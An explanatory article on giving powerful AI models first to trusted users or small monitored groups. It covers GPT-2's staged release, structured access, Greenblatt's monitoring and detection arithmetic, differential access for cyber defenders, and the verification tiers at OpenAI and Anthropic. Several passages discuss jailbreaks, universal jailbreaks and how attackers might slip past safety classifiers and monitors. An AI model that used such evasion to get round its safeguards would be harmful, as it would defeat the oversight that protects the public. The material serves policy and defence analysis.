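# Giving AI models to trusted users or small groups first, and whether each user can be closely monitored

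## What does it mean to give a few users access to an AI model first?

AI companies sometimes let a small group use a powerful model before anyone else can, or use a version with fewer restrictions than the public gets. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The aim was to let them repair their own systems. The public got no access, and Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

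A company that gives a few users access first wants some of the model's benefits (here, repaired software) while few people can use it to do harm. By June 2026 the leading companies were converging on this strategy for their models that were best at hacking, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The strategy's success depends on how well a company chooses its users and how closely it monitors them, and the monitoring depends on where the model runs.

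### Where the model runs

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model answers. A company can publish that file so that anyone can download it and run the model on their own machines. Or it can keep the file on its own servers, or on those of a cloud partner such as Amazon or Google. People then send requests and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests.

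When the model stays on a server, every request passes through machines that the company or its partner controls. The company can log each request, link it to an account, limit how many requests the account sends, block some requests and close the account. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the company can't do any of this, and that person can retrain the model to remove any refusals it learned.

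OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its GPT-3 models through an API instead of publishing them. One was that it could not predict what people would do with the models and wanted to be able to change the terms of access if harmful uses appeared. Anthropic used the same power much more drastically in 2026, when it suspended and later restored access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

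Even with server access, a company cannot take back an answer by closing an account, and a person who has learned of an unrepaired software flaw still knows about it. The company also cannot examine records it has not kept, and some business customers have contracts under which it keeps none. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic on models of that class, because some attacks are spread over many requests and show up only when someone looks at the requests together.

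### Safeguards, and why they catch the wrong people

Companies use safeguards to limit ordinary users' access to a model's most dangerous abilities. The model itself is trained to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards are separate from the model, such as classifiers, which are AI systems that check requests or answers and flag or block those that look harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the requests the classifiers caught were harmless.

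Much expert work is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. An engineer testing her employer's web server and an extortionist attacking it would use much the same words to ask a model to find a weakness and write code that exploits it. In an example from biology, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful for designing gene therapies and potentially for designing a dangerous virus. It is often impossible to tell from the text of a request which purpose the user has in mind, and a good part of the case for trusted access is that knowing who sent the request sometimes makes this clear.

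People also deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards. A prompting technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims instead to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. So even a public model with full safeguards depends on someone monitoring what users do.

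### Early access, lighter safeguards and testing

People use "early access" for arrangements that have little in common except that each is limited to a few users. The launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 included three such arrangements.

Some customers, including the payments company Stripe, tried Fable 5 before its launch. In ordinary early access like this, customers get a product that the public will soon get too, and the company learns what works and what breaks. The customers' special access ends when the product is released to everyone.

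Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They got it on the same day that the public got Fable 5, so they had no head start, but their model would do work that Fable 5 passes to a weaker substitute. This kind of access does not have to be extended to the public later, and it can be limited to certain subjects as well as to certain users. For example, Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

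Evaluators such as the AI Security Institute get access so that they can attempt the misuse the company wants to prevent and report what they find. Harmful requests are an expected part of this work, although the same requests from a customer might be grounds for closing the account.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, fit more than one of these categories. Its users had early access, since Anthropic hoped to offer models of that class to everyone eventually. They also had the model before Anthropic had built the safeguards it thought a general release would need. This overlap causes much of the confusion about such programmes. A few weeks without incident among early customers who face every safeguard is poor evidence about users who face fewer. Unlike evaluators, neither group is trying to break the model.

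### Trusted users and small cohorts

*Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong about what AI companies should do to prevent misuse, suggests giving more access at first only to trusted users, or to "sufficiently few untrusted users that you can monitor them closely". It adds that the company must then actually do the monitoring. The author offers this tentatively, as something made up on the spot. The distinction is still useful, because giving access to each group is safe for different reasons and can fail in different ways.

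A company picks trusted users because it thinks they are unlikely to do harm. It makes this judgement before giving them access, based on evidence about the person or organisation, such as a verified identity, a line of work that explains the need, and a track record. If the judgement is sound, the company could in principle stop monitoring them afterwards. Anthropic comes close to this in some cases. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, through which security professionals apply for lighter safeguards, normally requires data retention, but an organisation that already holds an exemption can use the programme for its own internal work without any retention.

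A company can misjudge whom to trust. Even when it vets an organisation and judges it correctly, the person using the model may be a bad employee or a thief with a stolen password. The conditions of Anthropic's programme are largely meant to reduce this second risk. Organisations have to attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers also require background checks and cap the number of approved users at 75 and 25 respectively. If someone does misuse the access, the damage may well be worse than with an ordinary account because the safeguards are lighter.

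A company can also give early access to a small group of untrusted users. It has no strong grounds for thinking them harmless, but expects to detect misuse and stop it in time. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, describes what this would require for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. Greenblatt assumes that a team of non-experts would need hundreds of answers from the model, possibly thousands, before it helped them much towards a biological weapon. Several classifiers would screen each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. A single confirmed attempt would bring a permanent ban and a referral to the FBI. The scheme would still work if the classifiers missed most of the harmful requests, because the company would need to catch only one of the many a plotter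 had to make.

Greenblatt's scheme also includes a know-your-customer check, such as asking for a passport, so that a banned user cannot simply open another account. The company therefore knows who even its untrusted users are, but not whether they mean well.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that serious harm takes many answers from the model. Greenblatt concedes that the danger would look different if somewhere between one and thirty very good answers were enough, though he doubts that bioterrorism would work that way. He was writing when the models for comparison were GPT-4 and Claude 2, and he expected AI to do harm in hacking mainly by making large amounts of criminal labour cheaper. That expectation is less convincing now that Mythos Preview has found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in April 2026, and written many of the programs to exploit them, with no human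 steering. One instruction may now start a long stretch of work that ends in a usable attack, which leaves a reviewer less time to step in.

Close monitoring can also fail if a user repeatedly fools both the model and the classifiers at once. It also fails when the company stores the logs but nobody reads them.

Companies usually combine the two approaches. OpenAI, for example, first gave the image generator DALL·E 2 to 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users", according to the timeline in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Combining the approaches makes it hard to tell which one produced the results. They also limit growth differently, because a company can keep adding trusted users as long as it can vet them, but can expand a closely watched group only as fast as its capacity to monitor it.

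### GPT-2, GPT-3 and structured access

The practice dates back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonations and spam in bulk, so in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) it declined to publish the full model and released one with 124 million weights instead. In May it adopted a policy it called staged release, "the gradual release of a family of models over time", to give people time to study each version before the next. It released a model with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August and the full version in November.

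OpenAI limited the size of the GPT-2 models it released but not the number of users, since anyone could download the weights of each version. It could not see what people did with them, so when it decided on the May release it had to weigh "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because nobody could log how the model was used. Delaying the larger versions could only restrict access for a limited time anyway, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

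Research partners, however, were trusted users in the full sense. OpenAI gave four institutions the complete model before releasing it. One of them, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then write propaganda for each.

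With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI began limiting who could use the model. It kept the model on its own servers and required people to apply to join a private beta. Before an application built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to join the beta, far more than it could keep up with. In November 2021, it removed the waitlist for developers in supported countries, which it said its progress on safeguards had made possible (OpenAI, 2021).

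OpenAI could see how people used GPT-3, so it learned things that it could not have learned from GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. An early precaution, limiting the length of the model's answers, had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules.

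Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named the GPT-3 arrangement and set out a theory of it in *Structured access* (2022). People arguing over GPT-2 had treated a model as information, which a company either publishes or withholds. Shevlane proposed treating it also as a tool that people can use without holding a copy. The developer then has to restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from undoing the restrictions by modifying it or taking it apart.

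In a shorter summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that keeps control of its model can still withdraw it or restrict its uses. Starting with a few users is therefore useful, because the company can act on what it learns from them. Structured access does not require a small number of users, and OpenAI kept the same arrangement after it dropped the waitlist. Shevlane also wanted the depth of access to vary, with special logins that would let outside researchers see more of a model than paying customers can.

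The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since included phased access among its examples of safety measures, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In that example, a company starts with registered API users and opens the model further once monitoring has gone well.

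## Why would a trusted or small group be safer than the public?

A small group is likely to include fewer people who want to do harm than the general public does, and a company can examine each member more closely. How much safety this adds depends on how many requests an attacker needs to send and how often the company notices such a request. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris analyzed both factors in a January 2024 Redwood Research post on catastrophic misuse. Giving trusted users access first can also help even if the company catches no one, because defenders who get a powerful model before attackers do can fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

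### A separate service for biology

Greenblatt assumed that jailbreaks would keep working. Researchers had made slow progress in ten years of trying to make AI models resist them, so he looked for a way to offer a dangerous model safely even if a determined user could get it to answer anything.

On their own, the non-experts he was worried about would struggle to come up with good ideas for a biological weapon and would get stuck in production, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did. A model would help by giving them many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. To get that much advice, they would have to make many requests, and each one would give the company a chance to notice what they were doing.

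The company would first remove biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its main model, then check that the model was weak in the subject. For customers who need biology, it would train a copy further on the excluded material and offer that copy as a separate service. Users would have to pass an identity check, which would make bans harder to evade and plotters easier to prosecute. The service would cost perhaps five times the normal price, partly to pay for the monitoring and partly so that people would use it only when they had to.

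Greenblatt would train the biology model to refuse questions about weapons, but he relied more on a set of automated monitors that score each request and answer for links to bioterrorism and signs of an attempted jailbreak. He wanted the monitors to differ, so that an attacker would need wording that gets past all of them at once. The company might build one on a weaker model and another on a model as capable as the one it monitors. Some would be given only the requests or only the answers, and others a version with parts randomly left out or reworded. An attacker could not practise much, because a failed attempt could lead to a ban. The monitors might also consider the user's earlier requests and stated reason for wanting access.

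Experts in biology would read the requests that the monitors rated most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total, along with a random sample and possibly a few from every user. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would consider suing the user as well as banning them and telling the FBI. It might also ban the user's close associates for a while. An attempted jailbreak would be enough for a permanent ban, even without any sign of a weapons project.

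Many more requests would look only moderately suspicious, too many for people to read. The company could refuse these or pass them to a weaker model, much as Anthropic now does with Fable 5. In Greenblatt's example, experts read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, while the company diverts the most suspicious 2%. But a user whose request is diverted learns something about what sets off the monitors and can try again with different wording.

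Greenblatt also proposed a test in which the company would recruit specialists in biology and in language models, outline the defences to them, and have them try to get about 50 varied bioterrorism requests through. The service would pass only if the company was very likely to catch them. He wanted several such teams to try.

### What a 5% chance of detection adds up to

The monitors in this scheme can miss most harmful requests and still probably catch an attacker. Greenblatt supposed that the company could afford expert review of only 0.1% of requests, that a catastrophic project takes 100 harmful requests, and that each of these has a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer. If the requests are independent, all 100 get through with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The company therefore has about a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before the project is finished.

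More generally, if the company catches each harmful request with probability *p* and a project takes *n* of them, it catches the attacker with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *k* independent attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*k*. In the table below, *p* is 5% and *n* and *k* vary.

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching one attacker | Chance that at least one of 10 gets through | Chance that at least one of 200 gets through |
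|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 79% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 6% | 70% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Greenblatt himself noted that if more than 200 people try to build weapons with the model's help, one of them may succeed by luck. On his figures, the chance that at least one of 200 attackers succeeds is about 70%, even though each one alone would almost certainly fail.

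The number of attackers is roughly the number of users multiplied by the base rate, the share of users who intend serious harm. Nobody knows that share, but if it were one in 10,000, a service with two million users would have about 200 attackers and the 70% risk. A service with 1,000 users would probably have none, and the chance of it having an attacker who gets through would be about 0.06%. A company can reduce the number of attackers by choosing trusted users, which lowers the base rate, or by keeping the group small. On this arithmetic, vetting that keeps out nine attackers in ten reduces the expected number of attackers as much as cutting the number of users by nine-tenths.

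The bigger gain from a small group may be a higher detection rate. With fewer users, reviewers can read a larger share of what each one sends, and even a modest improvement in detection compounds over 100 requests. If the company has a 10% chance of catching each harmful request instead of 5%, the risk from 200 attackers falls from 70% to about 0.5%. At 5%, it would have to keep out 199 of the 200 attackers to get the same result.

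Greenblatt proposed a rule that if more than three FBI investigations into attempted weapons projects based on the company's models are open at once, the company has to close the service or make the monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more human review and raising the price. On his numbers, this helps a lot. If attackers come one after another, the chance that any of them gets through before the company has caught four is about 2.3%, however many more are waiting. If all 200 start on the same day, the company can expect to catch about ten of them on their first request. But the reviewers would have to work quickly, and the company would have to be willing to close a service that makes money because of four suspected plots.

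### Why cybercrime looked different

In biology, a few hundred harmful requests could be too many. For cybercrime, Greenblatt thought a company might tolerate up to 100,000. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that is not vastly better than they are would do harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. His goal was to keep the damage below $100 million, which works out at $1,000 per request.

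Greenblatt also thought it unlikely that a company could keep hacking skills out of its main model and put them in a separate service, so the monitoring would have to be cheap enough to cover every customer. A weak model would check all requests. More expensive monitors would check a random sample plus any suspicious ones, and people would read perhaps the worst 0.01%. If identity checks were impractical for so many customers, the company would estimate the total number of criminal requests and the likely damage, and introduce the checks if the estimated damage passed some limit. Greenblatt accepted that privacy concerns might block all this. He thought companies should tell users not to expect privacy from powerful models, much as they wouldn't expect it for emails sent to a contractor.

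Leaving out identity checks weakens the scheme more than the large allowance of requests might suggest. At a detection rate of 5%, a criminal sends an average of 20 harmful requests, including the one that gets them banned. If every ban held, it would take about 5,000 criminals to send 100,000 requests, which is within Greenblatt's own estimate of how many people hack for pay. Far fewer would be needed if they could open new accounts after each ban. A 5% detection rate is also probably too optimistic for a service on which people read only one request in 10,000.

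The allowance of 100,000 requests looks too generous for a model like Mythos Preview, which needs so little human steering. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI handled hacking roughly as Greenblatt had proposed for biology. They gave wider access to users they had checked and a more restricted model to everyone else.

### When the assumptions fail

The 99.4% figure depends on each of the attacker's 100 requests having a separate 5% chance of detection. Suppose half of all attackers know a trick that hides their requests from every monitor, and each request from the other half has a 10% chance of detection. The average detection rate for a first request is still 5%, but the company catches only half the attackers, whether they need 100 requests or 1,000.

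Greenblatt wanted varied monitors so that such a trick would be hard to find. His test with 50 requests is also useful here, because it shows whether the same people can keep getting through. If each request independently had a 5% chance of being detected, the company would catch about 92% of teams making 50 requests. If it caught fewer teams while the monitors still flagged 5% of all their requests, that would suggest some teams had found a reliable way to avoid detection. Testing only a few teams would not measure this precisely, but it might well reveal an obvious hole.

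The scheme is even more sensitive to the number of requests an attacker needs. If 30 were enough, the company would have to catch each request with probability 16% to get back to a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker. If five were enough, it would need 64%, and Greenblatt's scheme was meant to work without monitors that robust. His rule about open investigations would not help much either, because with five requests and a 5% chance of detecting each, more than three attackers would succeed for every one the company caught. Greenblatt doubted that so few requests would be enough, but said that this might be a crux and that he was not a biosecurity expert.

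Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, objected that the number would fall as models improved. He agreed that layers of monitoring and identity checks were the best approach for the near term. But once a model was better than any human expert in a relevant field, "a handful of queries that slip through a model's defences might be dangerous". Greenblatt thought that asking how to build a really bad bioweapon was too broad a request to be useful, but such a model might give a useful answer at the first attempt. Gleave pointed to AI systems for drug discovery, which might soon be better than people at finding toxic substances.

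Gleave also expected the attackers to change. A government has little reason to attack the safeguards on a model that is only as good as a human expert, because it can hire the expert. A superhuman model would be worth a serious effort to attack. The company would then face more capable attackers and could tolerate fewer mistakes, and Gleave was pessimistic that monitoring could keep working indefinitely. He thought that companies would eventually need a more principled solution or have to refrain from training such models.

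Greenblatt replied that this seemed right, but that it might happen only after AI had transformed the world and made human labour obsolete, in which case humans might not have to solve the problem. The main exception he could imagine was a specialised system that does most of the work of designing drugs, viruses or proteins from start to finish. He hoped its uses would be narrow enough for a person to screen every request, though he still found the prospect "pretty scary overall".

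The reply no longer looks convincing, at least for hacking, because Mythos Preview already surpasses most human experts and human labour is not obsolete. His fallback of having a person screen every request is still possible, but only for a service with few users. So if a single answer can do serious harm, the case for a small group is stronger than his main calculation suggests, and the case for a large group under statistical monitoring is much weaker.

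Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the models themselves will get harder to jailbreak. Greenblatt thought it plausible, though he was very uncertain, that the first dangerously powerful models would be considerably more robust because of larger scale or changes in architecture. But the KataGo experiments had made Gleave more inclined to think that robustness improves less with scale than he had supposed.

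### A head start for defenders

Besides attackers who already have an account, companies have to think about those who don't have the model yet but will soon get it, or something like it. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that companies use the time before then to give defenders an advantage by deciding who gets AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. It calls this strategy differential access. IAPS thought that companies had concentrated on preventing misuse and had paid too little attention to whether defenders could safely use the same abilities. Attackers may get these abilities anyway, by stealing a model, building their own or using a published model slightly behind the best. A company that holds its model back from everyone could leave defenders unprepared when this happens.

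IAPS describes three options, with no sharp boundaries between them. The choice depends mainly on how capable the model is, which IAPS suggests measuring on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute. The scale runs from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that rates high in one area and low in another should count as high.

With a fairly weak model, the company promotes access by making the model widely available, and may even publish the weights. It also offers defenders discounts or technical help to encourage them to use it. With a more capable model, the company manages access by giving some users more than others. In one example, makers of operating systems and large security firms get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write a demonstration of an exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking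 a particular target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against dual-use requests.

The strictest option, deny by default, is for abilities that would let a poorly resourced hacker operate like a state. Only a few selected defenders get access. The company can still help others without giving them access by running the model itself. For instance, it can simulate a foreign government's attack on a client's network and show the client where its defences are weak.

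IAPS would choose defenders by how much depends on them and by how well they can use the model and keep it secure. Apple, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike are good candidates on both counts, since fixing one of their products protects a huge number of customers. An electricity company may be just as important, but it may lack the staff to use the model, or its control equipment may be decades old. IAPS recommends giving access to the specialist firms that protect such companies. Independent researchers have the skills to find flaws in widely used free software, but they are numerous and hard to oversee. IAPS expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rise sharply.

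To get access, an organisation should have reasonable security, a record of dealing with incidents and no history of malicious behaviour, and it should be able to monitor how its own staff use the model. Users would log in with hardware security keys, or for riskier models perhaps only from secured terminals in controlled buildings. The company might review the permission regularly, or let it lapse once the organisation has finished a job such as repairing one piece of software. These precautions matter because an organisation with special access becomes an attractive target for anyone who wants the model.

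Companies can also require users of riskier models to accept closer monitoring, but IAPS recognises that this may put off the defenders it wants to help. A security firm's requests can reveal weak points in its own network or its clients' data, and the firm may have a legal duty to protect this information. Trusted users still need to be monitored when the aim is to give defenders a head start, but that monitoring can be harder to agree on.

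### How much is a head start worth?

Defenders need extra time because their job takes longer. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. Defenders may also be slower to start using AI. The quality of an AI tool matters far more to a power station than to a criminal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes defenders' slower adoption partly to the lack of standard ways to check it.

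*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race as a game in which each side attempts one step a week. Its chance of success depends on the step and on which AI model it has. An AI company moves first by choosing how many weeks the defender has a new model before the attacker gets it. The company wants to limit the damage from attacks, but it loses something with each week of delay.

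Their estimates for Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how the order of access can determine whether the exploit or the patch comes first. A step that succeeds with probability κ in any week takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks to produce an exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1). If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14), so on average the patch comes out first.

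In the full game, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time hardly changed the defender's losses, and the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When the two sides competed over two flaws, the company's best policy for Mythos Preview was to give the defender exclusive access to it for 24 weeks, which brought the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27.

The finding that a head start helps is more believable than the number of days. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly probabilities from benchmark results and other documents while playing a panel of five security experts. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random to allow for disagreement within the panel, and some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. But the best length fell from 24 weeks to 12 when there was one flaw instead of two.

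The game also leaves out much of what makes a head start difficult in practice. In the game, the attacker cannot get a comparable model from a rival company during the wait. The only defender has the new model from the first day, whereas a real programme leaves most defenders without it.

The two arguments for early access start to conflict over how many users to include. Limiting access to a few users helps prevent misuse, but a head start is most useful if every defender who can make good use of the model has it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a closed model may reduce the risk of misuse, but the benefit to defenders can then be narrow and depend on a company's private choices about who gets access. It presents OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which has grown to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams,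 as a middle course. In their policy memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt still consider both this programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing too limited in scope, and call on the US government to help expand such efforts.

More users would not be enough on their own. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare managed access to a quarantine, which gives people more time but does not cure the disease. They argue that defenders will waste that time unless someone also works on "triage, translation, and distribution". A faster model does little to speed up distribution. A finished patch takes about nine weeks to reach all of a program's users, at the rate Landolt and colleagues took from industry data, however quickly an AI wrote it.

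## How does a company decide whom to trust?

A company that offers lighter safeguards to some users has to decide who gets them, and it can rarely tell what users intend from their requests alone. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot of one such programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work unaided for hours or even days. Classifiers checked all the model's users for suspicious security work, and OpenAI expected this to hinder some honest developers. It wanted the programme to reduce the problem for people who could show they were defenders.

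Companies can verify an applicant's identity much more easily than their intentions, so they start with identity documents, then consider the applicant's employer, stated purpose and willingness to sign a contract. They learn how the applicant behaves with lighter safeguards only after granting access.

### Identity documents

Individual applicants to OpenAI's programme must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A contractor called Persona runs the process. Anthropic also uses Persona, which keeps the ID and the selfie. Anthropic requires the physical ID and does not accept photocopies, driving licences on a phone, employee badges or student cards.

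A successful identity check links the account to a real person whom the company can ban or report to the police. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, expects ordinary identity checks to do little more than leave a trail for investigators and deter some people. They have a one-time cost of under $2 per user.

A company learns almost nothing about a user's intent by checking their identity, since a criminal who hasn't been caught can have a valid passport. The check is also a weaker deterrent for someone who lives where the police won't act, or who works for a government that wants the attack to happen.

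An identity check also verifies only the person who opened the account, and a thief may be using that account a month later. OpenAI therefore gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to set up a physical security key, a small device they plug in or tap to log in. Passwords no longer work on these accounts, nor do codes sent by email or text message. This makes accounts much harder to steal remotely, though a member can still hand the key to a friend.

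### What more evidence buys at OpenAI

From the start, OpenAI thought that identity was enough for some access but not for all. In February, security teams that needed more permissive models could only express interest in an invite-only programme. In April, when OpenAI announced that it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, it added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Members of the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

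Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI preferred to rely on verification and other signals of trust, which it hoped to automate further. But it still had to choose who got GPT-5.4-Cyber, and it started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

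The programme's first named members included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI did not need a new verification system to establish that these were real companies with something to defend, so their membership is weak evidence of how well the system would judge an applicant OpenAI did not already know.

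In May OpenAI gave a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to some defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes examples of responses at each level of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw and offered a scanner for affected versions instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable local server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to run the exploit against a live website and tested the tool on the local server.

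The request in that last example named a website and gave no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. At this level, protection against misuse depends largely on the earlier decision to trust the user, though OpenAI said it paired the model with stronger verification, monitoring and limits on approved uses. It also said it designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable.

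That changed in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to be better at specialised tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining several into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of the programme, now called Daybreak. The Blue tier removes the separate safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but the model itself can still refuse. The Red tier provides the models trained for security work.

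OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or gaining an administrator's powers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Mistakenly approving someone for Red would therefore matter far more than mistakenly approving them for Blue. Blue may still help defenders with other work, since OpenAI recommends Red for the kinds of tasks tested here.

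By late 2026, OpenAI had three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | Safeguards and models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No special approval | Standard safeguards on general-purpose models | Reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking reported flaws |
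| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general-purpose models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |

Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for it, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Even so, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers got it at first, because of concern that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

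A verified identity now gives a user fewer privileges than it did in the spring. In May, members got fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best general model. In late 2026, someone with Blue access gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. In August, OpenAI described both the Blue and Red tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though a few may have it as an exception. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals on the original Astra for Blue users, but so far it has responded to more capable models by relying more on institutions.

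### An employer and a line of work

An organisation has an address, a reputation and usually some money to lose, and it can supervise its staff. It also leaves records that outsiders can look up. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program shows in some detail which records an AI company might ask for.

The programme began in April 2026 with a form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, which people could use to request adjusted safeguards if the existing ones blocked legitimate work. It had one level of access until October, when Anthropic introduced three. One of these, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply for it with a photo ID and a description of their work, while organisations must also verify their business.

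Red Team Access covers penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It also covers developing exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and the evidence they need depends on what they are:

- A company with its own testing team has to prove that it has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its lead, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications or published research.
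- A testing firm can qualify with a single proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws.
- A smaller firm without such a proof must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It needs at least two certified testers, and a client reference or similar document from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a source other than the applicant, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Specialized Access, for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks linking banks, involves a longer review with the US government.

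These requirements make it slow and expensive to pose as a security firm. A criminal could register a company today, but would have to wait a year, find two certified testers and produce a client. A patient group with money could still meet the requirements or buy a real testing firm. The testers' certificates are also ambiguous evidence, because they show that someone can break into computers but not whether they would do so legally.

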